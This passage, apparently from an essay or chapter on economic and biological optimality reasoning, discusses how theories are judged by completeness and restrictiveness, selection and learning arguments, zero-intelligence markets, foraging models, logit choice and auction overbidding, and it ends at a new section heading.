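A restrictive theory can of course be wrong, so restrictiveness needs a partner that measures success on real behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, start from the point that raw accuracy is hard to interpret. Predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55% of the time would be a striking success, but the same rate would be a terrible result for the movement of the Earth. They therefore compare a theory with both a simple baseline and the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

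completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

When many people have answered the same question, the average of their past answers is a good estimate of the best possible prediction. Suppose shoppers on average spend 30% on apples on Monday and 40% on Tuesday. Predicting an even split on both days gives a total squared error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Under the theory that the share is constant, the best prediction is 35%, which gives an error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The theory removes 90% of the avoidable error, so its completeness is 0.9.

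Much of the work on these measures uses lotteries. Experimenters ask people what sure amount of money would be as good to them as, say, a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs. Economists call the answer a certainty equivalent. Under expected utility theory, people value a lottery by the expected utility of its prizes, as in the boat example. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, also allows for people giving too much or too little weight to some probabilities. Both theories specify what a person treats as best, so both are versions of the optimality assumption with different objectives.

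Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete for lotteries, but the best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists several other settings in which economic models predict almost as well as the best machine-learning algorithms, including choices between risky options and average cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Liang adds that the algorithms might outperform the economic models with more data.

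Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive given how flexible the theory is. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generated random certainty equivalents, constrained only so that a plainly better lottery was never valued less than a worse one. Prospect theory, with three parameters, fitted those quite well too. So some of its success with real people comes from its ability to fit almost any sensible set of valuations.

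Counting parameters would not have revealed this. In simulations, Cueva compared a version of expected utility with the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people take prizes at face value but distort probabilities. Both had two parameters. When the simulated people were expected utility maximisers with some noise in their answers, two standard methods that penalise theories for each extra parameter identified the right theory only 48% of the time, because the dual theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cueva's compression method, which penalises the range of data a theory can fit, was right 99% of the time. A predictor who goes by fit alone can therefore attribute the wrong objective to an agent because the wrong theory is more flexible.

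### Where the predictive content comes from

Completeness scores usually come from theories whose parameters researchers have fitted using data from people in the same experiment. Someone predicting how a new group will behave has no such data and must rely on earlier research. To measure how well a theory predicts in that situation, Einsiedler draws the parameters at random from a distribution based on earlier estimates and averages the prediction error over many draws.

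The data are answers from 179 people in Zurich about 25 lotteries. The baseline prediction is the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes. For the 95% chance of 20 francs, the midpoint is 10 francs, the average payout is 19, and people's average answer was 15.16. Besides prospect theory and expected utility, Einsiedler tested disappointment aversion, in which people can give less weight to the better prize because they dread missing it. The table shows each theory's completeness. A negative score means the theory predicted worse than the midpoint.

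| Theory | Parameters fitted to the experiment | Parameters drawn from earlier estimates | Share kept | Parameters drawn evenly from the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% | −0.495 |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% | −0.209 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% | −0.827 |

The last column comes closest to showing how well a predictor does by assuming that people optimise, but not knowing what they want. A predictor who picks an expected utility maximiser at random from the permitted range does worse than one who ignores the theory and names the midpoint. With earlier estimates of people's tastes, the predictor can use the same formula to make a useful forecast. The theory that people value every lottery at its average payout has no parameters to learn and scores 0.493, so assuming a definite objective, even a crude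 one, gets the predictor about halfway.

Einsiedler's restrictiveness scores are consistent with this. Requiring only that a plainly better lottery is never worth less scores 0.046, on a scale where naming the midpoint of every lottery scores 0.25. Prospect theory's formula raises the score to 0.140, and the earlier parameter estimates raise it to 0.956. Most of what the theory rules out therefore comes from what researchers have learned about its parameter values.

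In the "share kept" column, expected utility has a higher percentage than prospect theory, but its fitted completeness is lower, and prospect theory still predicts better with earlier estimates. The 3% for disappointment aversion is very uncertain. Its score of 0.020 has a standard error of 0.136, so the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.29, nearly half of the fitted score. The test is also slightly too easy for prospect theory and expected utility, because the 812 estimates behind their parameter values include some from the study that produced the Zurich data.

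The scores also depend on how the draws are averaged. Einsiedler averages the errors of many separate draws, which penalises a theory for uncertainty about its parameters. A sensible predictor could average the predictions first. For prospect theory with parameters drawn evenly from the permitted range, the average prediction has a completeness of 0.811, against −0.495 for a typical single draw. That range already excludes many odd tastes, but the result shows that the formula contributes more than the last column of the table suggests. The averaged prediction does much worse for expected utility (0.298) and disappointment aversion (0.060).

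Prospect theory's formula also helps predict how answers vary from person to person. When Einsiedler treats the permitted range as a population of people with different tastes, prospect theory scores 0.700, about the same as when the tastes come from two other experiments. Expected utility and disappointment aversion score slightly below zero, because their formulas can't produce as much variety as the Zurich subjects showed.

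*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) uses the Zurich lotteries to compare economic theories with AI systems that make predictions. The researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 the average answers and asked it to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents. In one set-up the model wrote the program without running any code, and in another it could run and revise code for up to 20 rounds. Both predicted real people about equally well, with completeness of 0.988 and 0.989 against a baseline of average payouts. But when the researchers supplied 100 made-up lottery values instead, restrictiveness was 0.328 when the model could not run code and 0.025 when it could. A model that could run code was able to fit nearly any pattern, so its success with people was weaker evidence that they follow a particular one.

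A simplified prospect theory with two parameters predicted real people's answers almost as well as the AI systems did, and it had a restrictiveness of 0.584. A theory can therefore predict these answers very well even if it could not have fitted most other answers.

The programs are a further clue. On the human answers, the model that could run code used a formula with a utility for prizes and weights for probabilities, the family that includes prospect theory, in all ten of its attempts, compared with only 10% of its attempts on made-up data. Nobody had told it to use such a formula, and it had used others when they fitted better. However, the Zurich data are public, and the model may have learned from its training that economists describe lottery choices this way.

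## Why behaviour comes close to the optimum

The counting argument depends on the agent having some tendency to choose well. Conscious calculation could produce that tendency, but so could practice, competition between firms, natural selection, or constraints that rule out the worst acts. Practice and selection remove large mistakes much faster than small ones, so they tend to bring behaviour close to the optimum but seldom exactly to it.

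### Practice with feedback

Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) gives the example of an expert billiard player who shoots as if he knew the physics. When asked how he picks his shots, the player may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman still expects the assumption that he knows the physics to predict his shots very well, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow get about the same results as the physics would give.

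The argument depends heavily on the player being an "expert", someone who has already practised and succeeded. The same forecast would fail badly for a beginner. Billiards players can also learn unusually easily from practice, because they see within seconds whether a shot worked, the table will be the same tomorrow, and they can try thousands of shots.

Many activities are hard to learn by trial and error. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, sets out two conditions for trial and error to lead to the best act. The agent must be able to tell whether one act worked better than another would have. There must also be a route to the best act on which every small step is an improvement. Alchian compares the agent to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. If it always crawls upwards, it can reach the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound,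 because it would first have to climb down.

Alchian thought the evidence overwhelmingly showed that business life doesn't meet these conditions. If a firm raises its prices, and demand and profits both go up in the same month, the manager can't tell whether the new prices helped.

The commuter with a dozen routes home is somewhere between the billiard player and the manager. Suppose the time on each road varies from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes. To be fairly sure that one road is d minutes faster than another on average (a gap of two standard errors), she has to drive each of them about

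n = 2 × (2 × 5/d)² = 200/d²

times. She needs only two drives on each road to detect a ten-minute difference, and eight to detect a five-minute one. A one-minute difference takes 200 drives on each, or more than a year and a half of working days. She will soon learn to avoid the slow roads, but may never find out which of two good ones is quicker. The Minneapolis drivers fit this pattern, since few of them took the fastest route exactly but most came within a few minutes of it.

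People can also learn from each other. According to Alchian, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and this is where customary markups, accounting ratios and advertising policies come from. A manager who follows such a rule may not know why it works. Imitation spreads good practice to firms that never tested it, but they can just as easily copy something irrelevant that a lucky firm did.

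### Firms that survive

Milton Friedman makes a similar claim about firms. He says they behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to costs as to revenue. Managers don't do these calculations, and may say that they set prices to cover average cost. Friedman replies that it doesn't matter whether habit, chance or something else determines a firm's behaviour. If the firm happens to act as a well-informed maximiser would, it will prosper and grow. If not, it will lose resources and survive only with money from outside. He calls this process "natural selection", and concludes that we can accept the hypothesis of maximisation largely because it summarises the conditions for survival.

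Alchian had made a more modest argument three years earlier. A firm needs a positive profit to survive, but that profit can be far below the maximum. He compares competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. If every bakery in a town wastes a fifth of its flour, none of them has to close because of the waste.

Alchian uses an analogy to show how a predictor can make forecasts about firms that don't optimise at all. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be the next day, although no traveller knew where the petrol was. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing course.

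The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose some factories use ten workers and five machines, and others make the same product with five workers and eleven machines. If a worker and a machine each cost $10 an hour, the first kind of factory costs $150 an hour and the second costs $160. If wages rise to $13, the costs become $180 and $175. Every manager may truthfully say in a survey that the wage rise made no difference to how many people they employ. But the factories with more workers are more likely to close, and the average number of workers per factory falls, as a theory of profit-maximising firms would predict.

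Long survival is weak evidence that a firm chooses well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only the leaders of those pairs might mistake their luck for skill.

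In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's version of the argument. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) recounts that Winter tried to identify the conditions under which selection would favour maximisers, and that they turned out to be demanding. Firms must keep behaving in the same way for long enough for selection to act. Friedman allows that a firm may act by "random chance", but then its profit this year is no reason to expect a good decision next year. Similarly, the forecast about Alchian's travellers works only if they stay on their roads. If each of them chose again at random at every junction, the lucky ones would soon run out of petrol. Profitable firms must also use their profits to grow, which some owners don't want to do. And selection can only spread behaviour that some firm has already tried, so if no firm is maximising, competition can at most favour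 the best of the existing firms.

Selection is also slow when the differences are small. Suppose firms that maximise own 1% of an industry's capacity and grow by 10% a year. If the other firms don't grow, the maximisers will own half the industry after about 48 years, but if the others grow by 8% a year, it will take about 250. Few industries stay the same for that long, so a predictor can reasonably expect competition to have eliminated the worst practices, but not the slightly inferior ones.

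Even with plenty of time, the firms that maximise profit may not be the ones that last. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer shows that a firm with market power can gain an advantage by hurting its rivals more than itself. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is $12 minus their total output. When each makes four units, the price is $4, each earns $16, and neither could earn more by changing its output alone. If one makes five units instead, the price falls to $3, and that firm earns $15 while its rival earns $12. If survival depends on earning more than competitors, making the fifth unit improves the firm's chances even though it lowers its profit by $1.

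Friedman considered another argument for the hypothesis more important than natural selection. Economists had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems, and the results had repeatedly failed to contradict it. He admitted that this evidence was scattered and extremely hard to document. It is also hard to weigh, because a forecast that allows almost any outcome is rarely contradicted, as the consistency tests on random shoppers showed.

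### When markets favour accurate beliefs

Selection seems likely to work better in financial markets, because people who bet on false beliefs lose money to people who bet on true ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when people with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth.

A simple example shows the mechanism. Ann and Bob bet every day on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks the coin is fair. Both stake all their money, Ann with 60% of hers on heads and Bob with 50%, and the winning stakes share the pot in proportion to their size. When the coin lands heads, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio has grown by a factor of

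1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5.

If they started with equal amounts, Ann now has 88% of the money.

But suppose every day, before betting, Ann spends 5% of her wealth and Bob spends 2% of his. Over 100 days this multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by (0.95/0.98)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.045. The combined factor is about 0.33, and Ann finishes with a quarter of the money. If they continue, Bob will eventually own almost all the money, although he is still wrong about the coin.

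Blume and Easley prove a general result of this kind for economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every event that might affect them. In the long run, only patience and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth. Among equally patient people, those who update their beliefs by the rules of probability have an advantage, provided that they initially gave the truth some chance. Having fewer unknowns to learn about is also an advantage.

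These conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose someone wrongly fears a disaster that no company will insure against. They may save much more than a better-informed neighbour and end up richer because of the mistake. Real economies don't have a market for every event, so wealth alone is not a reliable sign of accurate beliefs.

A market's estimate can also get worse when the most accurate trader takes over. Massari notes in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that opposite biases no longer cancel out once one trader owns everything. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and two equally rich traders put the chance at 52% and 67%, their average is 59.5%, which is nearly right. But the second trader is slightly more accurate and will gradually take over, which moves the market's estimate to 67%.

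### Shoppers who choose at random

Practice and selection take time, but a constraint can affect behaviour immediately, even when the agent pays no attention to what is best. The economist Gary Becker showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) with the example of shoppers who choose at random.

Suppose a thousand shoppers each have $5 to spend on fruit, when apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, and each picks a random point on the budget line. Their apple purchases are spread evenly between zero and 5 kilos, so on average they buy 2.5 kilos of apples and 1.25 kilos of pears. If the price of apples doubles to $2, nobody can buy more than 2.5 kilos, and average apple purchases fall by half to 1.25 kilos, even though none of the shoppers has thought about the price.

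Purchases fall partly because the price rise has made the shoppers poorer. To separate the two effects, Becker gave them enough extra money to afford the old average basket, which now costs 2.5 × $2 + 1.25 × $2 = $7.50. With $7.50 each, the shoppers can buy anything from zero to 3.75 kilos of apples, and the average is 1.875 kilos, still a quarter less than before the price rise.

Becker also considered shoppers who stick to their old purchases whenever they can. Suppose they begin evenly spread along the original budget line and also receive $7.50 after the price rise. Those who bought up to 2.5 kilos of apples can still afford the same basket. The other half can't. If they keep buying the same amount of pears and cut back on apples, the average across all shoppers falls from 2.5 kilos to about 2.2.

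The usual economic forecast, that people buy less of something when its price rises, holds on average even for shoppers who are careless or stuck in their ways. In a passage Murray quotes on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, Becker attributes downward-sloping demand to a general principle that covers much irrational behaviour as well as rational behaviour. When apples become more expensive, people can no longer afford baskets with a lot of apples, however they choose among the baskets they can still afford.

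The forecast is much less reliable for a single shopper. Without the extra money, a random shopper has a 25% chance of buying more apples than before when the price doubles, because she happened to buy few the first time. With the extra money, the chance is 37.5%. In either case, the average purchase of a thousand such shoppers is practically certain not to rise.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions against reading too much into this. The claim is true if it means that total demand responds to prices as economists expect, but that does not make the result efficient. For example, a shopper who chooses at random still buys an average of 2.5 kilos of apples on a Monday, even if she hates them.

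### Traders who bid at random

Becker took prices as given. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether random behaviour could also produce sensible results in a market where traders set the prices.

The experiment grew out of a course at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls asking students to write programs to trade in a simulated market. The students found this difficult and wanted him to enter a program of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code.

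The market had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of an unnamed good, and each seller had a private cost. A buyer who paid less than the value kept the difference, as did a seller who received more than the cost. The traders used a continuous double auction, in which anyone can announce a bid or an asking price at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid matches or exceeds an asking price. In the market Sunder describes, supply and demand balanced at a price between $82 and $86, but none of the traders knew that.

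Gode and Sunder's programs chose prices at random, with no memory or learning. Their only restriction was that they could not offer a price at which they would lose money, so a buyer could bid anything from zero up to the unit's value, and a seller could ask anything from the unit's cost up to $200. A second version had no such restriction and chose any price from $1 to $200.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reviews experiments in which Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different patterns of supply and demand, and compared programs that traded at random with business students. They measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. Markets with human traders and markets with random traders that were barred from making losses both reached about 99%. Markets with random traders that could make losses reached around 90%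 or less. Sunder writes that he and Gode were convinced a bug explained the result, and spent months looking for it.

This happens partly because the price of a trade doesn't affect the total profit. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and the seller's cost is $40, their trade creates $60 of profit whether the price is $45 or $95. The no-loss rule prevents trades that would reduce the total, and traders who keep making new random offers will eventually find most of the profitable trades.

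The market can still lose efficiency when the wrong people trade. Suppose there are two buyers, with values of $100 and $60, and two sellers, with costs of $40 and $80. The best result is one trade, between the $100 buyer and the $40 seller, which creates $60. If the $60 buyer trades with the $40 seller first, leaving the $100 buyer to trade with the $80 seller, each trade creates only $20, so efficiency is $40/$60, or 67%. Random bidding makes this less likely than it sounds, because buyers with higher values draw their bids from a wider range and so tend to bid more. Sunder reports that in a simplified model with an unlimited number of traders who ought to stay out, expected efficiency never drops below about 80%.

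Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. They described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but doesn't know what the good is worth to her and has no reason to care if she overpays. Traders have to refuse losing trades themselves, so the rule builds a small amount of rationality into the programs. This objection seems right, and the comparison between the two kinds of random trader supports it, because both traded under the same auction rules.

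Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converged. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random no-loss traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for simple learning programs, which estimated from recent trades how likely an offer was to succeed. So the no-loss rule was enough for an efficient result, but stable prices required traders who took some account of the market.

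The efficiency result also has conditions. In the original simulations, every trade cancelled all outstanding offers, and the remaining traders drew new random prices. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, the no-loss rule is no longer enough for efficiency without this redrawing. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, though it slightly reduces efficiency when traders do redraw.

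A predictor who assumed that all twelve traders in the random market were skilled profit-seekers would have forecast its efficiency almost perfectly, despite being wrong about every trader. If a buyer values a unit at $120, her next bid is equally likely to be $5 or $115, so working out her best bid doesn't help to predict it. A correct forecast about a market is therefore weak evidence that anyone in it optimises. This matters if the rules change, because someone who assumes the traders are skilled would expect them to cope when old offers stay in force, but the random traders do not.

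### When to leave a berry bush

Winter's requirement that successful behaviour persist is easier to meet in biology, because animals inherit much of what they do. Biologists can also test whether individual animals come close to the optimum by comparing how long they spend on an activity with the optimal duration.

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Eric Charnov's *Optimal Foraging: The Marginal Value Theorem* (1976). Charnov asked how long an animal should stay in a patch of food that it is gradually using up. Suppose a bird feeds on berry bushes, and flying from one to the next takes T minutes on average. After t minutes at a bush it has eaten g(t) berries. It finds the easy ones first, so g(t) rises more and more slowly. Over a long day, the number of berries it eats per minute is

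R(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

The best length of stay is where R(t) stops rising and starts to fall, so that its slope is zero. Writing g′(t) for the rate at which the bird is finding berries at time t, this happens when

g′(t)·(t + T) − g(t) = 0, or g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

The right-hand side is the bird's average intake over the whole habitat, including the time it spends flying. So the bird should leave when its current rate of finding berries falls to that average. Until then, another minute at the bush raises the average, and after that it lowers it. If some bushes are richer than others, the bird should leave each one at the same current rate, so it should stay longer at the richer ones.

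For example, suppose g(t) = 60t/(t + 4) and the flights take T = 9 minutes. The current rate is g′(t) = 240/(t + 4)², which equals the average when t² = 4T, so the bird should stay for √36 = 6 minutes. By then it has eaten 36 berries, and both rates are 2.4 per minute. If the bushes were 16 minutes apart, it should stay for √64 = 8 minutes, because longer flights make it worthwhile to search each bush more thoroughly.

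| Minutes at each bush | Berries eaten there | Berries per minute, including flights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.7 | 2.14 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 2.31 |
| 12 | 45.0 | 2.14 |

The bird could come close to the optimum without doing any of this algebra, by leaving whenever it has gone a certain number of seconds without finding a berry. Natural selection could adjust that number over many generations, but it would act only weakly near the optimum. A bird that stays nine minutes at each bush instead of the optimal six eats less than 4% fewer berries. A bird that leaves three minutes too early eats 11% fewer, so a bird that is unsure of the best time does better to stay a little too long.

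### Dung flies and other foragers

Geoffrey Parker and Robin Stuart applied this reasoning to mating in *Animal Behavior as a Strategy Optimizer* (1976). Male yellow dung flies look for females around fresh cowpats. When a female has already mated, a new male's sperm displaces that of earlier males, and the longer he mates, the more of her eggs he fertilises. As with the berries, each extra minute adds less than the one before. Afterwards he guards her until she has laid her eggs, then searches for another female. Guarding and searching together take about 156 minutes and correspond to the bird's flight between bushes.

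From these figures, the model predicts that a male should mate for about 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36. This supports the model, because Parker had measured how fertilisation increases with mating time in earlier experiments and so had not chosen the curve to match the answer. The prediction could easily have been wrong by an hour. The five-minute difference may reduce a male's payoff very little if the payoff is as flat near its peak as in the berry example, but it could also mean that the model is missing something.

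The marginal value theorem has a more mixed record across species. Peter Nonacs reviewed 26 studies in *State Dependent Behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001). Many experiments supported the theorem's general predictions, such as longer stays when patches are further apart. Its predictions of exact times were less accurate, and the animals usually stayed longer than predicted. If the animals had been bad at timing, some should have stayed too long and others should have left too early, so errors mostly in one direction suggest that the model itself is biased.

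Nonacs looked for the source of the bias in the assumption that an animal wants only to gather energy as fast as possible. He simulated foragers that had other goals too, such as avoiding predators and finding mates, and whose best choice depended on how well fed they were. Their best strategy was usually to stay in a patch longer than the theorem predicts. A well-fed animal, for instance, has less to gain from gathering food faster and may have a lot to lose by travelling in the open. The animals studied may therefore have been choosing well by a standard that the theorem leaves out, but the simulations can't show that this happened in any particular study.

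### Adjusting the model until it fits

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised this way of rescuing a model in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They complained that when one explanation of a trait as an adaptation fails, biologists tend to replace it with another, and rarely consider that the trait might not be an adaptation. If an animal falls short of the optimum in one respect, a biologist can always suppose that it faces a trade-off with something else, and by adding enough constraints could make almost any behaviour look optimal.

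The spandrels in Gould and Lewontin's title are the tapering triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. They are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on rounded arches, although artists have decorated them so well that they seem to be the purpose of the design. Gould and Lewontin argued that some features of living things are similar by-products, and that others are due to chance or to the way an organism develops. Schoemaker also worries that optimality arguments in every field are flexible enough to encourage people to look only for confirming evidence and to rationalise what they find.

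John Maynard Smith had already answered earlier criticisms of optimality reasoning, including Lewontin's, in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), and he and Parker developed the answer in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). They accept that biologists doing these studies assume that animals optimise and do not test it. The biologists test a specific proposal about what the animal is trying to achieve, which options it has, and what constrains it. When the forecast fails, they would naturally revise one of those parts. On this view, we can infer from the birds that overstay that energy is not their only concern.

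This is a reasonable account of how biologists use the models, but it means that a good fit can't count as independent evidence that animals optimise. Gould and Lewontin's complaint also still applies wherever the revising never stops. A revised model is useful for prediction only if it does well on new cases. Suppose a biologist watches birds stay too long at their bushes, then adds to the model a danger from hawks just large enough to account for it. The improved fit to those birds is not evidence that hawks are the cause. But the revised model also implies that birds should overstay less where thick cover between the bushes protects them from attack, and the biologist can test this by timing birds there. If those birds overstay just as much, the hawk explanation is wrong.

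## When mistakes scatter and when they follow a pattern

Practice and selection remove large mistakes faster than small ones, so most of the mistakes that remain should be cheap. The model of an agent who either optimises or picks at random leaves this out, because it makes a chess player who errs as likely to give away a queen as to play the second-best move. Logit choice, which appeared earlier in a version for two chess moves, makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If an agent has N available acts, the chance of act a is

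P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [exp(λ·u(a₁)) + … + exp(λ·u(a_N))],

so it is proportional to exp(λ·u(a)). Here u(a) is the payoff of the act by the agent's own objective, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to differences in payoff. Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, calls λ the precision. An agent with a precision of zero chooses completely at random, and as the precision grows, the chance of any act outside the optimal set shrinks towards zero.

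Under this rule, the ratio of two acts' probabilities depends only on the gap between their payoffs. With λ = 1, an act is 2.7 times as likely as one worth a point less and 20 times as likely as one worth three points less. Better acts are always more likely, so if only one act is optimal, it is the most likely act and the best single guess. This holds for any rule that makes better acts more likely.

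### One good act among many

How often that guess is right depends on how many other acts are nearly as good. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent chooses between an act worth 10 and an act worth 9. The agent chooses the better act with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If there are thirty acts worth 9 instead of one, that probability falls to e/(e + 30), or about 8%. The better act is still the most likely choice, since each of the others has a probability of only 3%, but a predictor who names it will be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

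More generally, if m other acts are each worth d points less than the best one, the chance of the best act is

1 / (1 + m·exp(−λd)),

which is above one half only if λd is greater than the natural logarithm of m. With thirty alternatives and λ = 1, the best act has to be at least 3.4 points better than the rest before the agent will choose it more often than not.

Predicting a near-optimal act works much better here than predicting the best one. Suppose there are also 300 bad acts worth 2 points each. The agent then has an 8.2% chance of choosing the best act but a 99.2% chance of choosing one within a point of it, even though only 31 of the 331 acts are that good. Its average payoff is 9.02, about 90% of the maximum. The Minneapolis drivers, who seldom took the fastest route but usually lost only a few minutes, may have faced payoffs like these.

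The agent has to see the thirty acts as different. Suppose a shopper can have an apple or a pear. If the predictor lists the pear thirty times because there are thirty identical pears in the box, the formula cuts the predicted chance of an apple from 73% to 8%, even though the shopper's choice hasn't changed.

An agent can also be less likely to choose the best action than a worse one, even when its misjudgements have no bias. Suppose a commuter knows that her usual road takes 20 minutes. Two unfamiliar roads each take 21, but her estimate for each is equally likely to be ten minutes too high or ten minutes too low. She stays on her usual road only if both estimates are too high, which happens 25% of the time. Otherwise she takes a road whose time she has underestimated, which gives each slower road a 37.5% chance. A predictor who names the fastest road will therefore be right less often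 than one who names either of the others.

The objection that any behaviour can be called optimal also applies to logit choice. Stahl proves that any behaviour is a logit solution to some problem if the predictor can choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour. For a single choice, the predictor can set each act's payoff to the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it. If someone drives to work 90% of the time and cycles 10%, payoffs of −0.11 for driving and −2.30 for cycling reproduce this exactly with λ = 1. Stahl concludes that economists could stop interpreting behaviour as optimisation and look instead for rules that predict new behaviour well. That conclusion seems too strong when the payoffs are set independently of the behaviour, for example from a clock or a price list.

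### Small losses with large effects

If many actions are nearly as good as the best one, a careless agent loses little. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen pointed out in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985) that the agent's mistakes may affect other people much more.

Suppose a town has one baker, who has no costs and sells 12 − p hundred loaves a day at a price of p dollars. Her best price is $6, at which she sells 600 loaves and earns $3,600. Then demand weakens, and she can sell only 10.8 − p hundred. Her best price is now $5.40, at which she would sell 540 loaves and earn $2,916. If she doesn't bother to change the price, she sells 480 loaves and earns $2,880. Keeping the old price costs her 1.2% of her profit, but it makes her sales fall by 20% instead of 10%.

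This happens because profit hardly changes near its peak. The baker's loss grows with the square of her pricing error, while the change in her sales is proportional to the error. Akerlof and Yellen called behaviour with such small losses near-rational, and used it to explain why a fall in spending could cause a recession instead of just lowering prices. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the idea to competitive markets. In its model, changes in demand can affect total output, rather than only prices, if some firms hire and produce more whenever demand rises. Doing so costs those firms little.

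So a predictor who assumes that the baker optimises will forecast her profit almost perfectly but get the fall in her sales wrong by half. Whether near-optimal behaviour is close enough to optimal depends on which of the two the predictor wants to know.

### Auction bids that were too high

Economists argued about the same point after running auctions in the laboratory. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. The experimenters privately tell each participant what the item is worth to them, and the winner keeps the difference between that value and their bid. If N bidders have values spread evenly upwards from zero and care only about their average winnings, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid (N − 1)/N of their value, which is three quarters when there are four bidders. In the experiments, participants consistently bid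 more than the equilibrium amount.

Glenn Harrison argued in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989) that researchers should have measured these errors by how much money the bidders could expect to lose, rather than by how far the bids were from the prediction. He concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to reject the simple models.

The losses can be small. Suppose four bidders have values between zero and $10, and three of them bid as the theory predicts. The fourth bidder's probability of winning with a bid of b dollars is (b/7.5)³. If her value is $8, she should bid $6, which gives her expected winnings of $1.02. Bidding 10% too much reduces them to 95 cents. If her value is $5, the same percentage error lowers her expected winnings by only about one cent.

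Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose experiments Harrison had criticised, replied in a comment with the same title. Harrison had reported only the median loss, and a typical bid in these auctions is unlikely to win, so its size makes little difference to what the bidder can expect to earn. In the example, the bidder with a value of $5 would lose only 16 cents by bidding nothing. They quote the economist Daniel Friedman, who observed that the errors would be negligible by Harrison's method even if four or more people all bid at random between zero and their values.

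The total losses were not always small. In one series of experiments, participants earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, but would have earned $48.42 if they had all bid as the simple theory predicts. Some of that gap may have come from everyone bidding too much at once, since a bidder who lowered only her own bids would not have recovered all of it.

Flat payoffs also don't explain why the errors went in one direction. The bidder with a value of $8 loses seven cents by bidding 10% too much and only five by bidding 10% too little. If people had just been careless, and their rivals had bid as the theory predicts, low bids should have been slightly more common than high ones.

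Raising the stakes is a more direct test. In the logit formula, multiplying every payoff by 20 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 20, so careless errors should shrink. Cox and colleagues report experiments that multiplied the winnings by three, and others by as much as 20. Bids remained significantly above the prediction. The higher stakes had no significant effect, and the small change was towards even higher bids.

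One explanation is that the participants disliked risk, and bid more to improve their chances of winning something. In the model that Cox and colleagues favour, a bidder bids

(N − 1)/(N − 1 + r) of her value,

where r is 1 for someone who cares only about average winnings and is lower for someone who dislikes risk. With four bidders and r = 0.7, the bid rises from 75% to 81% of the value. On this account the bidders were optimising, and the predictor had the wrong objective.

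Harrison later applied his criticism to experiments that seemed to refute expected utility theory, and judged the anomalies that survived it to be "the clear exception". His warning is worth heeding in any experiment where a wrong answer costs a few cents, but low stakes did not cause the errors in the auctions.

### When most people make the same mistake

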